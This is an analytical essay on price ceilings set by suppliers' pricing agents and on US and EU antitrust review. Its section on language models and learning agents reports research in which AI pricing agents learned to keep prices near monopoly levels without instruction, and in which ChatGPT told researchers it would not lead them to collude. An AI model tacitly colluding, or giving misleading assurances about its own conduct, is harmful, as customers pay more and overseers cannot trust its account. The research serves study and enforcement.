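Software that tracks resale prices is lawful in itself, but the Commission is concerned that it makes price-fixing more effective by identifying the dealers who discount. The Commission cites its four 2018 decisions against the consumer electronics makers Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer, which it fined a total of about €111 million. Many online shops match one another's prices automatically, so getting one discounter to raise its price could also raise prices at shops that the manufacturer had never contacted.

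Banning, a Dutch law firm, complained that the draft guidelines did not explain when a maximum price amounts to a fixed one. The two examples in the final text help with rebates and threats, but not with a pricing agent that fills in the ceiling as the pump price unless the owner types a lower one, because the owner is neither paid to accept the ceiling nor punished for refusing it.

The European rule is still clearer than the American one. Since *Leegin*, a US plaintiff who proves that a supplier and its dealers used a ceiling as a fixed price must also show harm to competition under the rule of reason. In the EU, the same proof would normally be enough, although the supplier may try to show that customers benefited.

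### What a pricing agent changes

In many fuel markets, prices drift down until one company raises them and hopes the others will follow. That company loses customers in the meantime. The Norwegian companies avoided this by raising prices at the same time, but they relied on overnight faxes and station staff. An agent connected to the pumps could raise prices at two hundred stations to a new ceiling in the same second, so no station would have to go first and none would lag behind by accident.

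An agent that only caps prices cannot turn the ceiling into the price everyone charges, because raising the ceiling doesn't change a station's own price. The agent would also have to set a default price. Foros and Steen found that some Norwegian stations received a "suggested price" from headquarters and could only press the "accept" key. Owners can overrule a modern default, but a busy owner who has to act several times a day to stay below the ceiling may soon stop trying. The station would then charge the maximum, even with no understanding with its competitors and no penalty for charging less. A supplier can avoid this and keep the benefits of a cap by having the software reject prices above the ceiling and otherwise leave the station's price alone.

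An agent also makes a price cut visible almost at once, which can make cutting unprofitable for the two dealers at the $60 ceiling. A cut to $59 earns a dealer an extra $169 a day until the other dealer matches it, and costs it $15.50 a day afterwards. If the match takes a week, the dealer gains almost $1,200 and takes about eleven weeks at the matched price to lose it. If the match takes an hour, the dealer gains $7 and is worse off before the day is over. Faster detection reduces the profit from a cut only if the second dealer, or its software, reacts. Discounting stays just as profitable if the supplier sees every dealer's price but neither passes the information on nor uses it to adjust the other dealers' prices.

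Software could also weaken a focal price. The state ceilings on credit card interest rates were public numbers that applied to every lender and rarely changed. An agent can give each station a different ceiling, change it several times a day and show it only to that station's owner, so competing dealers have no common number to settle on. But they could still see one another's pump prices and might come to expect that everyone charges whatever the software allows. That expectation can survive cost changes better than a fixed number can. Foros and Steen noted the same advantage in the Norwegian system, where prices could follow costs without anyone mistaking the change for a price cut.

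Keeping ceilings private also hurts customers, because motorists who cannot look up the maximum price cannot tell when a station is overcharging. A supplier with many dealers who face little competition therefore has a good reason to publish its ceilings. Where its dealers compete closely, as in a town with ten of its stations, publication helps motorists less and gives the stations a common price to settle on.

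## Whether pricing agents coordinate without being told to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. If two sellers' pricing agents separately learn that cutting prices is unprofitable, customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, without any agreement between the sellers. The three camps disagree about how often this happens, and so about how much the existing tests miss. Courts can already review a supplier's contracts with its own dealers, so the tests would miss cases where rival suppliers' agents learned to keep prices up with no contract between the suppliers.

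### The standard experiment

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the experiment that most later studies copy in 2020. Two simulated sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to make. In every period both agents choose a price at the same moment, then see both prices and their own profit. They do not know how demand works, and they cannot communicate except through their prices. The share of potential buyers who choose the first seller is:

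q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 stands for people who buy nothing. The cheaper product sells more but does not take the whole market. At $1.47, the competitive price, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. At $1.92, the monopoly price, their combined profit is highest. Researchers place the agents' profit between these two levels:

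profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the agents earn as much as a monopolist would. The table applies the demand formula to 100 potential buyers.

| Both sellers charge | Each earns | Best price for a seller that undercuts | What it earns in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $22.29 | none | no gain possible |
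| $1.70 | $30.42 | $1.57 | $32.14 |
| $1.92 | $33.75 | $1.66 | $40.99 |

A seller that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 earns an extra $7.24 in that period. If the other agent responds by dropping to the competitive price, and both stay there for just one period, the first seller loses $11.46 compared with staying at $1.92. An agent that punishes cuts this way, and raises its price again when its rival does, makes undercutting unprofitable.

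High prices alone do not prove that pricing agents are coordinating. An agent may charge a lot because it has not discovered that a lower price would be more profitable, and a better-designed rival could then take its customers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes high prices in general from collusion, the narrower case in which the firms' behaviour jointly sustains them. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices are less likely to last without collusion.

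### How fast agents learn

The 2020 agents used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each agent kept a table with one entry for every combination of last period's two prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries, which the agent updated one at a time. The agents reached high prices after about a million periods, which would take more than a century at one price change an hour.

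In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the table with neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. In 100 simulated runs of the same market, the agents cut their prices and then raised them. After about 50,000 periods, their average profit gain was about 30%, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 60%.

Frick then switched off learning and forced one agent at a time to undercut the other for a single period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases the other agent cut its own price in the next period, and the two then matched each other's prices and raised them back in small steps. But after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, the cut was unprofitable in 41% of tests. An unprofitable cut is therefore poor evidence of learned punishment by itself, because a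 seller near the competitive price has little to gain from cutting. The way prices fell and recovered after the cut is better evidence.

When undercutting was profitable, it usually raised profit by only hundredths of a percent or less. Frick averaged the gain over 100 periods, so a 0.02% gain corresponds to about 2% of one period's profit.

Slow learning is still an obstacle. At one price change an hour, 50,000 periods is almost six years. A fuel wholesaler's agent that changed its ceilings four times a day would need 34 years. A developer could train the agent in a simulation first, but Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down when agents moved from the training environment to the market. Adding sellers also weakens the effect. With three agents, the average profit gain in Frick's study fell to about 25%, and with four, the agents took about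 100,000 periods to make many of the price cuts unprofitable.

### Language models and their instructions

Language models need no such training, because they already have a general idea of how business works. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest version August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put them in the same market. In each period, a model received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers asked it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Their main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 and lasted 300 periods per run.

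They compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. The first repeatedly told the model not to undermine profitability, and the second told it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were significantly higher under the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. Lack of knowledge did not explain the difference, since models given the first instructions answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor would sell more.

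The models' notes suggest that avoiding price wars was one reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and the first instructions produced more of these sentences. To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

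The punishment in these runs was mild. With the first instructions, a 10-cent cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about one cent by the other in the next period. With the second, the other agent's cut was about a fifth of a cent. When one seller had the first instructions and its competitor had the second, the competitor charged less and earned more. So a more aggressive rival may be able to undercut some of these high prices.

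In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Its average price was $1.79, and its average profit was $27.19 per 100 potential buyers, a profit gain of about 43%. That profit is still well above the competitive level, but less than GPT-4 earned with the same instructions.

The wording of the agent's instructions matters for a supplier because the supplier would write them. A wholesaler that tells its agent to protect its dealers' profitability might get higher pump prices without intending to soften competition. Asking the model for reassurance would not help much, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

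### Rules that sellers choose from a dashboard

Many sellers use software that follows fixed rules, such as matching the lowest competitor, and does not learn. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) recruited 966 people online and paired them. Each person set up a pricing rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools, and the two rules then competed for 50 periods. Each pair played five such games, and players could change their rules between games. Prices could range from 2, the competitive level, to 10, and in each period the cheaper seller made the only sale.

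The researchers gave different pairs different help.

| What the dashboard offered | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rules themselves | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that steered users towards higher profits | 4.15 |
| The warning and three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning and a button that set up a matching rule starting at 10 | 5.28 |

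The neutral chatbot made no significant difference, but every version with the warning raised prices. The button raised them the most, even though only 40% of that group's rules were of the matching type. The researchers also paired rules from each group with rules from people who had received no help. In these pairings, the button raised prices by only 0.63, about a third of its original effect. Much of the increase therefore came from both sellers having seen the same suggestion, as competing dealers would if their supplier ran the dashboard.

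Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, give a theoretical reason why matching rules raise prices. Suppose two sellers can charge only a low price or a high one, and the first seller's software always charges the low price. The second seller does better with software that copies its competitor's price than with software that always charges the low price. At first, both still charge the low price. When the first seller next revises its software, its best choice is to start at the high price and then copy its competitor, so both stay at the high price. This works because the software reacts much faster than the owners revise it, and because each seller can work out its competitor's rule by trying a few prices. Both conditions are plausible for two gas stations with automatic pricing.

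Such high prices do not fully count as coordination without instructions, because people chose the rules and a software provider suggested some of them. A plaintiff could argue that the button was an invitation to coordinate, which would not be possible if each seller had thought of the matching rule independently.

### German gas stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017 and stations' prices are public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

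This pattern is informative because software that simply predicted demand better should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that stations in fully automated markets became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow increases.

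The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing. MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations, and Bichler and colleagues give 28% for markets with two.

The researchers didn't know which stations had the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations. A station might adopt software because its margins were already changing, so they estimated the effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they took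 as a sign that its headquarters was supporting the software.

The study is more relevant to suppliers than the simulations are, because it measures what happened when a brand apparently encouraged its stations to automate. But it does not show whether the agents learned to coordinate. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. Prices could have risen because competitors shared a vendor, because separate agents learned to match cuts, or because the software followed a matching rule from the start. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or fuel brand.

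### When agents compete instead

Other simulations have produced competitive prices. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learning tended to produce high prices, while two methods based on neural networks generally ended up closer to the competitive level. Prices were even less likely to stay high when the two sellers used different methods. Frick, however, found that one of the same methods, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the other seller did. The choice of method therefore does not reliably predict how an agent will price in a particular market.

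Whether pricing agents collude also depends on how they learn. Bichler and colleagues describe a study by Abada and others in which Q-learning agents that experimented enough did not collude at all. In another, by Asker and others, the result depended on whether the agent learned only from the price it had just charged or also worked out what other prices would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) cites a mathematical result that if two sellers' agents both have "vanishing swap regret", their average price must approach the competitive level. An agent meets this standard if, over time, it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. A regulator could in principle test for this without having to establish intent.

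Better predictions can also make collusion harder. Clark and Ershov cite a 2019 model by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker in which more accurate demand forecasts help colluding sellers adjust their prices but also let each one see when undercutting the others would be most profitable.

Suppose two stations earn 40 cents on each gallon and evenly split sales of 8,000 gallons on an ordinary day and 20,000 before a holiday. A station that took all the sales for a day would gain $1,600 on an ordinary day and $4,000 before the holiday. If the resulting price war would cost it $3,200, it has no reason to cut its price on an ordinary day. A station that cannot tell the days apart, and expects one in ten to be busy, would gain $1,840 on average, so it would not cut its price either. With a good forecast, it would undercut its rival just before the holiday, unless both stations lowered their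 prices in advance to remove the incentive. A supplier that sends its dealers accurate forecasts could therefore make them compete harder on the busiest days.

### What carries over to a supplier's agent

All these simulations and experiments have rival sellers and no supplier. Simulations in which a supplier sets a wholesale price or caps its dealers' prices are hard to find, if any exist. Fish and colleagues came closest to a ceiling when they told the model that no customer would pay more than a certain amount, such as $4.51 when the monopoly price was $1.92. This limit discouraged the model from trying absurd prices, but it was too high to work like a supplier's cap.

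One agent that sets the price at all ten of a wholesaler's stations does not need to learn to collude, because it already decides for all of them. The price it learns depends on whose profit it maximises. If it maximises the ten stations' combined profit, trial and error should lead it to the price a cartel of the ten would choose. It would probably get there much faster than Frick's agents did, because it would not have to learn how a rival reacts.

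An agent that only caps prices learns less than one that sets them. If every station charges $3.25, sales are the same whether the ceiling is $3.40 or $3.50, so the agent learns nothing from changing it. It learns something only when the ceiling keeps a station from charging more or when stations treat it as the going price. In the second case, sales would fall as the ceiling rose, and an agent working for a wholesaler with a fixed wholesale price should lower it again. Learning would then correct the focal-price problem, provided the wholesaler gains from low retail prices.

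The experiments carry over best to two rival wholesalers with separate agents. Each agent could monitor prices at the other's stations and respond to a cut by lowering its own ceilings. But reward and punishment keep prices high in the simulations, and ceilings reliably provide only the punishment. A lower ceiling forces stations to cut their prices, while a higher one only allows them to charge more. A station with no competitors nearby would probably raise its price to the new ceiling, but ten competing stations in a town might not. Agents that set pump prices directly could raise prices as well as cut them. If they learned to keep prices high this way, a court would find no agreement between the wholesalers.

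The wholesalers' agents could also learn to keep wholesale prices high, with the stations taking the place of the customers in the standard experiment. Banning price caps would not prevent this and could bring back the double markup.

Competing dealers may also run their own agents under one supplier's ceiling. Suppose the ceiling in the standard market is $1.70. A seller then gains $1.72 by undercutting, compared with $7.24 at the monopoly price, and loses $8.13 from a period at the competitive price, compared with $11.46. It would therefore be easier for the agents to hold prices at the ceiling than at the monopoly level. But they could have settled on $1.70 without a ceiling. The ceiling rules out anything higher, but it is unclear whether it would also lead agents that would otherwise have charged $1.55 to drift up to $1.70. In the laboratory experiments on focal prices, human sellers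 mostly did not. To test this with learning agents, researchers would only need to remove every price above $1.70 from the standard experiment and see whether the average price rises.

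## Whether case-by-case review can detect the harm

In *Khan*, the Supreme Court predicted that case-by-case review would identify harmful price caps. To identify one, a court must work out what dealers would have charged without the cap, and it cannot tell that from the prices they charge under it.

In the two earlier examples, a $60 ceiling saved a lone dealer's customers $20 a unit, but cost the customers of two competing dealers an extra $10 a unit when both dealers settled on it. The accounts under the cap are identical in both cases, so they don't show whether the cap helped or harmed customers.

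| | Lone dealer | Two competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $50 | $50 |
| Retail price | $60 | $60 |
| Units sold | 40 | 40 |
| Supplier's profit | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Dealers' profit | $400 | $400 |
| Price without the cap | $80 | $50 |
| Units sold without the cap | 20 | 50 |
| Effect of the cap on customers | $600 gain | $450 loss |

Invoices and sales records contain only the first five rows. The lawsuit is about the last three.

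### A case from start to finish

The plaintiff must first prove an agreement, which is easy against a supplier whose contracts impose the ceiling. If two rival wholesalers' agents have separately learned to keep prices high, the case fails for lack of an agreement, however much customers pay.

Next, the plaintiff has to define a market. The Supreme Court required this step for vertical restraints in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). American Express charged merchants higher fees than its rivals did and forbade them to steer customers towards cards with lower fees. The federal government and several states won a seven-week trial by showing that these terms had raised merchants' fees, but an appeals court reversed. The plaintiffs argued in the Supreme Court that they did not need to define a market because they had direct evidence of higher fees. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a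 majority of five, replied that this exception applied only to agreements between competitors. He reasoned that a vertical restraint often poses no risk to competition unless the firm imposing it has market power, which a court cannot assess without defining the market.

Thomas also treated cardholders and merchants as one market, because a card network cannot sell to one without selling to the other at the same time. This reasoning should not affect a fuel wholesaler, which buys and resells. A ride-hailing platform that capped drivers' fares could try to make the same argument, and the plaintiff would then have to account for the cap's effect on riders and drivers together.

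The plaintiff must then prove harm. Direct evidence is higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect evidence is market power plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The American Express plaintiffs relied only on direct evidence. They showed that the company had raised its merchant fees by an average of 0.09% of the purchase price between 2005 and 2010 and had not spent all of the increase on cardholder rewards. Thomas found this insufficient because they had not shown that the price exceeded the competitive level, and because the number of card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. Brunell (2018) thinks it is unclear whether a plaintiff must now always show reduced output.

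Such a requirement would make the harm from a ceiling easy to miss. Suppose demand at the two competing dealers grows from 100 − P to 120 − P just as the ceiling takes effect, and their sales go from 50 units at $50 to 60 units at $60. Price and output have both risen, which fits growing demand. But without the ceiling, the dealers would have kept charging $50 and sold 70 units.

Comparing the capped price with the competitive price can also make a cap look harmful when it lowers the price. The lone dealer's $60 is three times the supplier's cost of $20, so an expert could correctly testify that it is well above the competitive level. But without the cap, the price would be $80. Nachbar (2026), in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, argues that antitrust law prohibits only conduct that harms competition, so a plaintiff has to show how the conduct changed competition. For a price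 cap, that means comparing prices with and without the cap.

If the plaintiff proves harm, the supplier has to justify the cap, and it would probably point to the double markup. Ulrich argues that the existing test is well designed to reject weak justifications, since defendants must support them with evidence. A supplier whose dealers compete closely would struggle to produce that evidence. But it doesn't have to until the plaintiff has proved harm, so the court may never find out that its justification is weak.

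The plaintiff can still win by showing that the supplier could get the same benefit in a less restrictive way. For example, the supplier could sell to the lone dealer at the supplier's cost of $20 and charge a fixed fee of $1,200 a day. The dealer would then choose a price of $60 on its own, and both firms would earn what they earn under the cap. Many small dealers would refuse, though, because they would owe the fee even on slow days. Meese (2021) objects that this stage assumes a restraint's benefits come with harms. The lone dealer's cap lowers the price and harms no customer, so there is no harm for an alternative to reduce. A court that mistook the $60 price for harm might still strike down the cap because a fixed fee was available.

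In the last stage, the court balances the gains against the losses. Suppose a supplier caps three lone dealers and five pairs of competing dealers, all in one market. Customers of the lone dealers gain $1,800 a day and customers of the competing dealers lose $2,250, a net loss of $450. A court that considers alternatives would not need to calculate the net loss, because the supplier could keep the whole benefit by capping only the lone dealers, which is easy when software sets each ceiling separately. *Rule or Reason?* (Carrier and Lemley 2025) shows that federal appeals courts disagree about these last two stages, alternatives and balancing. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits include both. The Third and Seventh have generally balanced without considering alternatives. In *American Express*, the Supreme Court described a test that includes alternatives but not balancing, although it did not need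 to decide the point.

### How these cases end

Few cases get that far. For *The Rule of Reason*, Carrier (2009) searched for every federal case between February 1999 and May 2009 that mentioned the rule. In 222 of them, a judge entered a final judgment at least partly under the rule, and the defendant won 221. The exception was a government case against Visa and MasterCard, which had barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

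Carrier had already counted the cases from 1977 to 1999, and later extended the count to February 2021.

| Period | Final judgments | Plaintiff failed to prove harm | Court balanced harm and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 215 (97%) | 5 |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | at least 176 (98%), by subtraction | 1 |
| All | 897 | 809 (90%) | 26 |

The 97% failure rate that Carrier and Lemley give for the whole modern era covers only 1999 to 2009. The rate since 1977 is 90%, and it has risen over that period.

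A failure rate this high could mean that most plaintiffs have weak cases or that the test misses real harm. Suppose plaintiffs bring 200 cases and win 10, all involving harmful restraints. They lose 95% of the time whether those 10 restraints were the only harmful ones or another 90 were harmful too. Carrier counted outcomes and did not assess which restraints had done harm, so the figures fit either explanation.

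Many of the cases were probably weak, because the per se rule removes the clearest violations and triple damages encourage people to sue. In 66 of the 215 cases that plaintiffs lost on harm between 1999 and 2009, the court found only that the defendant lacked market power. Some of those defendants were probably too small to hurt anyone.

The counts also leave out many successful plaintiffs. Carrier excluded cases in which the judge refused to dismiss the claim or end it before trial, and defendants often settle after such a ruling. A count of final judgments would omit the Tennessee renters' suit against RealPage, which went ahead under the rule of reason and ended in settlements.

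Even so, one defendant loss in 222 judgments gives a supplier little reason to fear the rule of reason unless it expects a plaintiff to survive the early motions. The only plaintiff to win was the federal government, which can afford experts that a station owner like Khan usually cannot.

### Finding the price without the cap

Prices at comparable dealers outside the scheme are the simplest evidence. An uncapped station on a similar stretch of highway might show that the lone dealer would charge about $80 without the cap. Stations in the same town as the capped ones are a poor comparison, because they can raise their prices when their neighbours do. The best comparison is a dealer in another town with the same costs and number of competitors.

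A staggered start gives better evidence. Suppose a supplier caps its dealers' prices in one group of towns in March and in a similar group in September. Between February and April, the average price rises from $50 to $58 in the first group and from $50 to $54 in the second. Rising costs probably account for $4 of the increase in the first group, and the cap for the other $4. This comparison works only if the supplier did not choose the first towns because of their prices. If it started where dealers were overcharging most, prices there might have fallen anyway, which could make the cap look useful.

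Logs from the pricing software may record every price a dealer tried to enter, which older evidence could not show. If the lone dealer repeatedly enters $75 and the pumps reject it, the ceiling is clearly holding the price down. If dealers with competitors never try to exceed $60, and one that tries $57 gets an automated warning, the ceiling is probably holding the price up.

An expert could also rerun the agent without the cap. This is useful if the agent sets prices outright, because the expert can set it to maximise each station's own profit instead of the stations' combined profit and see how far the price falls. It is much less useful if the agent only sets ceilings, because the dealers choose the prices and the software doesn't model them. The expert would have to assume how the dealers behave, including whether they compete, which is what the parties dispute. If the agent's data only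 covers sales at prices up to $60, its estimate of how many customers would pay $80 would also be a guess.

Each of these methods also requires an assumption about what the wholesale price would have been without the cap. If it had stayed at $50, the lone dealer would have charged $75, not $80. In the case of the two competing dealers, the supplier would testify that without the cap it would have raised the wholesale price to $60, so customers would have paid $60 anyway. The plaintiff would have to show that a rival's offer or a long contract would have prevented that increase.

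Khan's case provided an accidental test of the pricing terms when a receiver ran the station without them and earned a higher margin. The trial judge was not persuaded that different prices would have increased the station's sales. The result also showed more about the dealer's margin than about what customers paid overall.

A supplier with a pricing agent could run this test on purpose by removing the cap in randomly chosen towns for a few weeks. It would have to uncap every capped station in a town, because a single uncapped station would still face competitors at the ceiling. The test is better at identifying helpful caps than harmful ones. A lone dealer would probably raise its price to $75 within days. Two competing dealers used to charging $60 might stay there out of habit, which would make the cap appear to have had no effect.

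### What stands in the way

Most of this evidence belongs to the supplier or its vendor, and a plaintiff needs some of it before a court will order them to hand it over. Harrington notes that an audit, which means feeding the algorithm many different inputs and studying the prices it returns, is possible only after that order. Publicly observable prices may be enough to start a lawsuit. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in the Atlantic City case the Third Circuit emphasised a sharp break from earlier price and occupancy trends.

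A driver who sues a fuel wholesaler would have less information. Pump prices are public, but the ceilings and their effective dates are not. The driver would also have to describe a plausible market. Carrier and Lemley complain that courts use narrow market definitions to dismiss antitrust cases before either side has gathered evidence.

In discovery, the vendor may resist showing its code because it contains trade secrets. A court can let only the other side's lawyers and experts see it, which protects the secrets but adds to the cost. Frequent retraining is a more serious obstacle, because if the vendor overwrites each version of the agent, nobody can rerun the one that set the caps in the months at issue. A supplier that expects to defend its caps should keep dated copies of the agent and its data.

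An agent that sets four price ceilings a day at each of two hundred stations sets 292,000 a year, and an expert also has to match each one with the fuel cost and competitors' prices at that hour. But with that many prices, even a short comparison can be informative, so frequent changes hurt a plaintiff mainly when nobody has kept the records.

### Tests between the two rules

Courts or legislators could use a test that is easier to apply than the full rule of reason and less severe than the per se rule. The table applies six such tests to the two versions of the example.

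| Test | Lone dealer (cap lowers the price) | Two competing dealers (ceiling raises the price) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look, if the court accepts any plausible justification | Sends the case to full review | Sends the case to full review |
| Quick look, if the court ignores the justification | Wrongly condemns | Condemns |
| Presumption from shared data or high acceptance rates | Wrongly presumes harm | Presumes harm |
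| Safe harbour for suppliers with less than 30% of the market | Depends on how the court defines the market | Wrongly protects a medium-sized supplier |
| Harrington's test, adapted to price caps | Clears | Detects harm if the dealers' caps started at different times |
| Presumption limited to competing dealers that charge the ceiling | Clears | Presumes harm |

In a quick look, a shortened form of the rule of reason, a court can condemn an obviously suspicious restraint without detailed proof of harm unless the defendant offers a plausible benefit. Any supplier can argue that its price ceiling prevents a double markup, so the court would have to go on to full review whether the ceiling was harmful or helpful. *American Express* also leaves little room for a quick look at a vertical restraint, since plaintiffs must define a market even when they have direct evidence of higher prices. A court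 could instead use a quick look to approve restraints, but it would then approve harmful ceilings along with helpful ones. *Disapproval of Quick Look Approval* (2022), a law review article, opposes this practice.

Shared data and acceptance rates both supported the claim in the Atlantic City case, as Wilson Sonsini summarises it. A legislature could turn either into a presumption of harm that the defendant has to rebut. Under either presumption, a supplier's cap on the lone dealer would be presumed harmful. The supplier's agent may well use every dealer's sales data to set that dealer's ceiling. The dealer charges the ceiling every day because it would like to charge more, so the caps that help customers most are also the most likely to produce a 100% acceptance rate.

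Shared data are an unreliable sign of an unlawful agreement, even where competitors use the same vendor. Sethi, who wants courts to act against algorithmic coordination, argues that non-public information is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an agreement. Clients may also accept most of a vendor's recommendations without an agreement. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models a vendor that has no agreement with its clients and tries to earn as much as possible from licensing. The vendor recommends higher prices than competing firms would choose when demand is strong and lower ones when demand is weak, but the average price is the same as under competition. Clients follow the recommendations because the vendor threatens to stop serving those that do not. Harrington had worked for a defendant in litigation over such software,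 though nobody connected with that litigation funded the study.

Neither fact should therefore be enough on its own. Choosing a threshold is also hard. The International Center for Law & Economics says the Atlantic City guests concede that the hotels frequently overrode the software, but that can be true even if the hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. A hotel that receives five recommendations a day and rejects 10% of them overrides the software more than 180 times a year.

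US courts have no fixed market-share safe harbour like the EU's 30% threshold in these cases, but they do something similar when they reject a claim because the defendant lacks market power. This test costs little to apply and spares small suppliers the cost of a lawsuit, but it can exempt the harmful version of the cap and not the beneficial one. If the market is one highway exit, the lone dealer's supplier has 100% of it and gets no protection for a cap that saves customers $20. The supplier of the two competing dealers would be exempt if it were one of several medium-sized suppliers with similar caps, as in Norway. A safe harbour based on the share of local sales under any supplier's cap would avoid the second mistake. It would still leave the lone dealer's cap to full review, where the supplier should win.

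*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) tests for an agreement between a software vendor and its clients by examining how the clients' prices change as more firms adopt the software. A vendor without an agreement wants each firm to pay as much as possible for the software, so it maximises the difference between a firm's profit with the software and its profit without it. Recommending high prices would raise a firm's profit without the software by more than its profit with it, because a firm without the software could undercut the firms that use it. The vendor therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level. If the firms have agreed to adopt the software together, the vendor maximises their combined profit, like the manager of a cartel. The price then rises as more firms join, because fewer are left to undercut them.

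The next table uses Harrington's formulas. Each firm sells a − 2p + P̄ units, where p is its own price, P̄ is its rivals' average price and a varies, averaging 100. Each unit costs the firm $20. If every firm charges the same price P, each sells an average of 100 − P units, as in the earlier examples.

| Share of firms using the software | Users' average price without an agreement | Users' average price with an agreement | Other firms' price with an agreement |
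|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $46.67 | $48.60 | $46.82 |
| 50% | $46.67 | $51.22 | $47.32 |
| 75% | $46.67 | $54.83 | $48.30 |
| 100% | $46.67 | $60.00 | none left |

Nearby firms outside a scheme are a poor comparison, as the last column shows. At 75% adoption, users charge $6.53 more than the other firms, but the agreement has raised their price by $8.16.

To run the test, an economist needs to know which firms adopted the software, when they adopted it and what they charged. The result can be wrong if early adopters differ from the other firms. For example, if firms with high costs adopt first, the average price may fall as others join, which could hide an agreement. The test also fails if every firm in the market belongs to the agreement from the start, whether or not it uses the software, because they all charge the monopoly price throughout. A vendor could try to defeat the test by keeping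 its prices flat, but Harrington points out that this would reduce its profit.

Two studies have found the pattern, one of German gas stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, and one of US apartments by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts. They also found that rents in an area rose as more buildings used the software, including at buildings without it.

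Harrington designed the test for a vendor whose clients can refuse the software. A supplier's dealers often cannot, so a dealer's adoption is weak evidence of whether it has an agreement with the others. The comparison can still reveal harm. Suppose the supplier caps one of the two competing dealers in March and the other in June. The price should rise from $50 to $60 only in June, because until then the uncapped dealer has no reason to treat its competitor's private ceiling as its own. Capping more lone dealers would leave the average price among capped dealers at $60. The test therefore gives the right answer in both versions, as long as the supplier did not cap both competing dealers on the same day. It would not show whether the two dealers had agreed on $60 or had each settled there alone, but the plaintiff would not need to know that under the rule of reason.

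The acceptance rate, meaning how often dealers charge the ceiling, is more useful if a court considers it only where dealers compete. A court could presume harm when several neighboring dealers nearly always charge the ceiling even though their margins leave room to charge less. The supplier would then have to show what the dealers would have charged without the ceiling. The Court of Justice of the European Union used a similar approach in *Eturas* (2016), which concerned a booking system that capped the discounts travel agencies could offer. The court held that agencies that knew of the cap could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption, such as regularly giving larger discounts.

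This presumption would clear the lone dealer's cap and apply to the two competing dealers. It would miss dealers that keep a constant distance below the ceiling, as many Dutch gas stations did with suggested prices. It would also wrongly flag a $60 cap on competing dealers that had already been keeping their prices at $70, because the cap would save customers $10 even though every dealer charged the maximum. The supplier could respond with its dealers' prices from before the cap or the results of switching the cap off in a few towns. It could produce either far more easily than a driver or a station owner could.
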